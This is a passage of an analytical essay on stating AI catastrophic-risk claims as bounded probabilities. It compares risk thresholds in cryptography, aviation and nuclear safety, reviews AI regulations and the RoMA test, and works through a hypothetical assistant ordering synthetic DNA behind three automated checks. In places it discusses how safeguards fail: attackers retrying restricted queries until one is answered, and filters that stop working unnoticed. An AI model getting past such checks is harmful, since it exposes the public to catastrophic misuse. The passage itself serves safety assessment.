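Smith tries to repair the de minimis principle by replacing its probability threshold with one based on how abnormal an event would be, which roughly means how much it would call for a special explanation. For example, a particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but its winning would not be abnormal, because some ticket has to win. Lundgren and Stefánsson present three arguments against this theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023). Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected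 Utility Theory* and suggests possible changes.

Smith's idea might not help AI developers much. If a model picks its words at random and a weapon design is one of its possible answers, producing the design could be like drawing an unlikely lottery ticket. The developer then couldn't dismiss that answer as abnormal, however improbable it was.

### Who sets the total

One could reply to Lundgren and Stefánsson that the threshold should apply to the total risk. They agree that this rule would not treat a certain death as negligible, but they doubt that anyone could use it. To decide whether a new chemical's risk was negligible, a regulator would have to consider everyone it might ever affect, along with other chemicals that people might introduce later. This version would therefore save no effort, which was part of the reason people wanted the principle.

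Terje Aven and Seif have defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) discuss whether it would help to add a requirement about how well people understand a risk. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the same dilemma arises at any level of certainty, as they argued in their 2020 article. For example, ten million one-in-a-million risks of death add up to ten expected deaths, even if each risk is well understood.

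A risk budget would partly solve the practical problem. A regulator could set a total and give each activity a share, as privacy engineers divide δ among queries, without predicting every activity in detail. But the regulator would also have to limit the number of activities. If ten companies each meet their limit by keeping their risk of catastrophe to 1% a year, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10% in a year and 63% in ten years.

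No company can solve this alone, because none controls how many competitors there are. Companies also have an interest in a generous total, since they receive much of the profit and bear only part of the harm. A government can set a total for companies in its own country, but an epidemic could begin elsewhere and cross the border. A worldwide total would require governments to agree on how to divide it, and countries without an AI industry might reasonably object to accepting risk for others' benefit.

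Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk, which means leaving it out before weighing the options, from accepting it, which means considering it and deciding that the benefits are worth it. Their objection applies to a developer who reaches a low P by leaving out rare kinds of failure, or to a regulator who approves each system separately and never adds up their risks. It does not apply to a developer who includes every small risk in P and then argues that the expected loss is acceptable.

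### When the claim is enough

"With high probability" can be enough when the probability applies to the whole period and all relevant systems, the evidence covers the rare failures that matter, and there is a credible limit on the worst loss. Someone with legitimate authority also has to compare the system with safer alternatives and judge that its benefits justify the risk. The offline research agent might eventually meet these conditions, because its developers can count its runs, check its work before using it, and limit the damage from any one bad action.

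A high-probability guarantee is not enough today for a public assistant that might give out a weapon design. Tests that find no failures can support a failure rate of about one in a million per query, but a year of heavy use might require one in a hundred trillion. Attackers also choose their own queries, and the victims would have had no say in accepting the risk. The developer could reduce the possible harm or the number of risky queries by removing dangerous knowledge from the model or restricting who can use certain abilities.

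If the possible loss is extinction, and nobody can agree on an upper limit for L, a small P alone does not show that the risk is acceptable. Comparing the risks of releasing and withholding the system could still justify release. If withholding it carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and releasing it carried a one-in-a-million chance, release would be safer however large L was, because the loss would be the same in both cases. The developer would need good evidence for both probabilities, and a company that wants to release its product has a reason to exaggerate the risk of withholding it.

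## Choosing the number and writing the claim

A developer who argues that a catastrophe is improbable enough has to compare its probability with some limit. People in cryptography, aviation and nuclear power set such limits long before AI developers needed one. Cryptographers rely mainly on the number, while aviation and nuclear regulators do not accept a number alone.

### Security levels in cryptography

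Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits. At a security level of 128 bits, a common choice, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and an attacker who does only part of that work has a proportionally smaller chance of success.

This limit covers deliberate attack, which makes it a better model for a public AI assistant than a limit on accidents. But it covers only known attacks, and if someone discovers a faster one, the security level of every key drops at once.

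Cryptographers also limit the probability of accidents. AES-GCM, a method that protects much of the traffic on the web, needs a different number for every message encrypted under the same key. If a number repeats, an attacker may be able to forge messages. NIST's 2007 standard for the method allows a repeat with probability at most 2⁻³², or about one in four billion, over the whole life of a key. Software that picks 96-bit numbers at random may therefore encrypt at most 2³² messages before it changes the key. That many messages form about 2⁶³ pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, so by the union bound the chance of any repeat is at most 2⁻³³. The standard sets a tolerance for the whole period and limits the number of uses to stay within it.

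### Aviation's number and its second rule

US aviation rules require worse failures to be rarer. The table shows the limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration for manufacturers of large aircraft.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
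| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one per ten million hours. Adding up the rates of every possible catastrophe to check this total was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

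The limit for each way to crash is therefore a share of a total risk budget, and it is based on there being 100 such ways. An aircraft with 1,000 independent ways to crash could meet the limit for each and still exceed the total tenfold. Nobody has a comparable count of the ways a language model could fail catastrophically.

The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, regardless of the failure's probability. Engineers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight and show that the aircraft would survive. The FAA treats several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It exempts failures that any experienced person would agree will not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for an exemption.

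A newer rule covers hidden failures, which nobody notices when they happen. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes accidents and incidents caused partly by earlier standards that did too little to control such failures. Since September 2024, manufacturers have had to limit the risk of catastrophes that result from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden failure is present must be at most one in 1,000, and once it has happened, the probability of the second failure must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

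In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden fault is present with probability 0.004, and a second fault occurs with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ during a 2.5-hour flight. The probability of both is 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is within the numerical limit for a catastrophe, but the pair breaks the new rule because the hidden fault is too common. An AI developer would face the same problem if a filter had stopped working without anyone noticing and the model's own refusals were the only protection left.

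The FAA also warns that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen. It does not think anyone can usefully put numbers on pilots' errors.

Both the number and the single-failure rule depend on engineers judging severity correctly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had rated such a malfunction as less than catastrophic.

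### "Practically eliminated" in nuclear safety

After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, designers of new reactors added equipment to limit the harm from a melted core. For some accidents, such as a hydrogen explosion that bursts the containment building, they found no realistic way to limit the release of radioactive material. Since 1993, safety objectives for new reactors in France and Germany have required designers to "practically eliminate" these accidents.

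IRSN's *The “practical elimination” approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020) sets out what French designers must do to claim that an accident has been practically eliminated. They must first try to make the accident physically impossible. If they cannot, they must show with a high degree of confidence that it is extremely unlikely. The International Atomic Energy Agency accepts the same two routes in its 2024 guidance and attaches no number to "extremely unlikely".

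French and German experts agreed in 2000 that meeting a general probability cut-off cannot demonstrate "practical elimination" of an accident. IRSN wants the regulator to judge each kind of accident separately, mainly on the engineering, with probabilities as supporting evidence.

Nuclear safety has numerical targets for both core damage and large releases of radioactive material. In 1999, an international advisory group set a target for severe core damage of below 10⁻⁴ per year for each existing reactor and 10⁻⁵ for future ones. It said that measures to manage such accidents could make large releases at least ten times less likely. The IAEA still gives 10⁻⁵ as typical for new plants. If 400 reactors each had a risk of 10⁻⁴ per year, the world could expect severe core damage about once every 25 years. Regulators can tolerate that rate only because the containment building should hold when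 a core is damaged.

Aviation and nuclear safety both pair a number with a rule that resembles a pure privacy guarantee. The resemblance is closer in aviation, where a manufacturer cannot excuse a fatal single failure by calculating that it is very rare. A reactor designer may argue that an accident is very unlikely, but only after trying to make it impossible. The IAEA still requires emergency plans for accidents that the designer considers eliminated.

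Regulators could also ask the public what failure rate it would accept. He et al. cite a survey in which half of the respondents would accept self-driving cars with a crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population". They do not say what period the rate covers, and the same rate per day would mean 365 times as many crashes as per year. They also give a threshold of 10⁻⁴ failures per item for robots that handle objects. At that rate, a robot that handles 10,000 items a day would fail about once a day.

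### What AI rules ask for

AI law has no equivalent of aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *Bounding the Black Box*, by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl, reviews the main rules as they stood in early 2026: the EU's AI Act, three Chinese regulations, NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. None of these defines acceptable risk as a number or gives a technical method for checking whether a system meets one.

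The AI Act requires the risk management process for high-risk systems to identify an acceptable level of remaining risk, but it does not specify that level. The Act also places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but this threshold does not limit how often a model may cause harm. The Council of Europe's treaty calls for measures that reflect the severity and probability of harm, without providing a scale for either.

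California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on frontier AI, sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, but the frameworks generally set no limit on how often those safeguards may fail. xAI's August 2025 framework did set one, allowing deployment if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries in testing. At a rate of one in 20, an attacker would have an even chance of getting an answer after about 14 independent attempts.

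### A limit set by an authority and checked by a test

Levy and Perl propose to separate the choice of a limit from the test of whether a system meets it. A public authority would first fix the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs that it covers. They compare this to a speed limit, which a society sets in the knowledge that some people will still die at legal speeds. The developer would then test the system with a statistical method called RoMA, which does not need access to the model's internal workings:

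1. Take an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and make many randomly altered copies within the permitted range.
2. For each copy, record the system's confidence in its strongest wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidence values follow a bell curve. If they do not, apply a standard mathematical transformation and check again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold.

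An extended version repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. The system passes if that bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

The bell curve lets the method estimate the probability of failures that never appeared in the sample. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, small enough for researchers to calculate the exact answer, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the truth. But when researchers tested language models by adding random typing errors, the confidence values often did not follow a bell curve even after the transformation, and in those cases the formal guarantee does not hold. The estimates can still be good. In one comparison, RoMA estimated a model's robustness at 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%.

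That comparison involved failures in about one case in 20. A probability of 10⁻⁹ depends on the shape of the curve six standard deviations from its centre, but a sample of a thousand values extends little beyond three, so it cannot show whether the curve has the right shape at six.

The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which for a margin t at 99% confidence requires

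number of inputs = ln(100)/(2t²)

With t = 10⁻⁹, this is about 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs. Simply counting clean tests would require 4.6 billion.

Levy and Perl have not yet certified a real system. In their emergency-braking example, they compare aviation's hourly limit with a failure rate per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If one misread image were enough to cause a crash, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per image could mean a risk of about 10⁻⁴ per hour.

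RoMA also treats failures as random accidents, and Levy and Perl explicitly exclude attackers. This is reasonable when the hazard is sunlight on a car's camera, but for an assistant that might help someone build a weapon, the certificate would leave out most of the risk.

However, the first half of the proposal, a public limit, does not depend on RoMA. It would be useful with any sound test because developers could no longer choose a limit after seeing the results. Outsiders could also repeat the test and show when a certificate was wrong. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety case arguments into hard standards because safety cases are meant to stay flexible and fit each system's circumstances. An authority could address much of this objection by fixing only the tolerable risk and letting developers decide how to show that they meet it.

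### The parts of a complete claim

Nobody can compare a developer's claim with a limit unless the two describe the same thing. A complete claim names:

- the event that counts as a failure, defined clearly enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened;
- the unit and the period, such as an order, a conversation or a year of service;
- the source of chance, such as the sampling of answers, the draw of queries or an assessor's uncertainty;
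- the users it covers, and whether they include attackers who adapt;
- the bound on the probability;
- the confidence in that bound and the evidence for it;
- the harm that could follow if the bound fails;
- the failures it assumes to be independent;
- the findings or changes that would make the developer withdraw it.

One bound may not be enough. A developer could state a separate bound for each level of harm, as aviation does. Similarly, some privacy researchers prefer to publish a curve of ε and δ values.

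The last item matters more for AI than for aircraft, because aircraft designs change slowly. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of verified safety cases that would let overseers trace how a system has changed. A claim about version 4 of a model should lapse when version 5 replaces it, unless the developer repeats the tests.

### A worked claim

Suppose a regulator tolerates a one-in-10,000 chance per year that an AI assistant causes a deadly epidemic, the same figure as the 1999 target for core damage in existing nuclear reactors. A real regulator might well choose a lower figure.

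If the assistant answers 10¹² queries a year and any of them could cause the epidemic, the tolerated annual risk of 10⁻⁴ allows a risk of at most 10⁻¹⁶ per query. By the rule of three, showing this directly with 95% confidence would take 3 × 10¹⁶ test queries with no failures.

Suppose the developer removes detailed knowledge of pathogens from the model and argues that its text answers can no longer cause this harm. The remaining danger comes from the assistant's orders of synthetic DNA, which it places a million times a year. The tolerance is then 10⁻⁴/10⁶, or 10⁻¹⁰, per order. This is a million times looser, but testing it directly would still take 30 billion orders without a failure.

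The developer can make more progress by looking only at dangerous orders. The following assumptions are invented for illustration:

- Ten orders a year are attempts to obtain the DNA of a dangerous pathogen. Any delivery counts as a catastrophe, because nobody could be sure of recovering the DNA before someone used it.
- Three automatic checks examine every order, and each misses 0.1% of the dangerous ones.
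- One per cent of each check's misses have a shared cause that defeats all three.
- There is a 1% chance that the safety argument is seriously wrong, in which case the three checks together miss 1% of dangerous orders.

The second column of the table gives the yearly risk from each source. The third column gives that risk if the DNA supplier also screens every order with its own staff and software, and misses 1% of dangerous orders whether or not the developer's argument is right.

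| Source of risk | Three checks only | With the supplier's screening |
|---|---|---|
| Separate failures: 10 × 0.001³ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Shared cause: 10 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Argument doubt: 0.01 × 10 × 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

With only three checks, the total is 11 times the tolerance, and about nine tenths of it comes from argument doubt. A developer who only multiplied the three miss rates would report 10⁻⁸, about 100,000 times too low. More accurate checks would hardly help, because the 10⁻³ from argument doubt would remain.

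This design would fail aviation's rule on single failures regardless of these figures. The developer cannot show that the three checks are independent, so they count as one safeguard whose failure alone causes a catastrophe.

The supplier's screening helps because it does not rely on the developer's argument. It reduces the two largest terms a hundredfold and brings the total well below the tolerance. If it missed 10% of dangerous orders instead of 1%, the total would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, slightly above the tolerance. The developer should therefore focus on finding out whether an order that gets past the developer's checks would also get past the supplier's.

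The supplier's screening does not cover the model's text answers. If the model still knew enough to guide someone who got materials elsewhere, all 10¹² queries would again count toward the risk, and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of catastrophe per query would use up the whole tolerance. The developer needs a separate argument that the risk from those answers fits within the rest of the tolerance.

### From a vague claim to a complete one

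The developer might have told the public, "Our assistant is extremely unlikely to help anyone obtain a dangerous pathogen." A complete version of the part about DNA orders could read:

> During 2027, the probability that at least one order placed by the assistant delivers the DNA of a listed pathogen to an unauthorized buyer is at most 6 × 10⁻⁵. One delivery could lead to a million deaths. The claim covers all customers, including attackers who adapt, provided they make no more than 50 attempts in total that year. The probability reflects the orders people place, the model's random sampling and the developer's estimate of a 1% chance that this argument is seriously wrong. Testers trying to beat the developer's three checks wrote 300,000 dangerous orders, and none passed all three, which supports a joint miss rate of at most 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. The supplier caught all 300 of the test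 orders it received, which supports a miss rate of at most 1%. The claim assumes that the supplier's screening does not fail for the same reasons as the developer's checks. The developer will withdraw the claim and stop taking orders if a dangerous order passes all three checks, if one method beats both the checks and the supplier's screening, if there are more than 50 attempts, or if the model or the supplier's screening changes before new tests are complete. The claim does not cover harm from the assistant's text answers.

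The bound is higher than the total in the table because it allows for 50 attempts instead of 10. The shared cause then contributes 5 × 10⁻⁶ and argument doubt 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The test orders are the weakest evidence in this claim, because real attackers may think of something the testers did not. The developer has to cover that possibility in the 1% for argument doubt, and outsiders may find 1% too low. At 5%, the yearly risk would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵ with ten attempts, which is within the tolerance, but about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ with 50, which exceeds it. A critic who preferred 5% could ask the developer to stop taking orders after 15 attempts instead of 50, which would keep the risk below 8 × 10⁻⁵.
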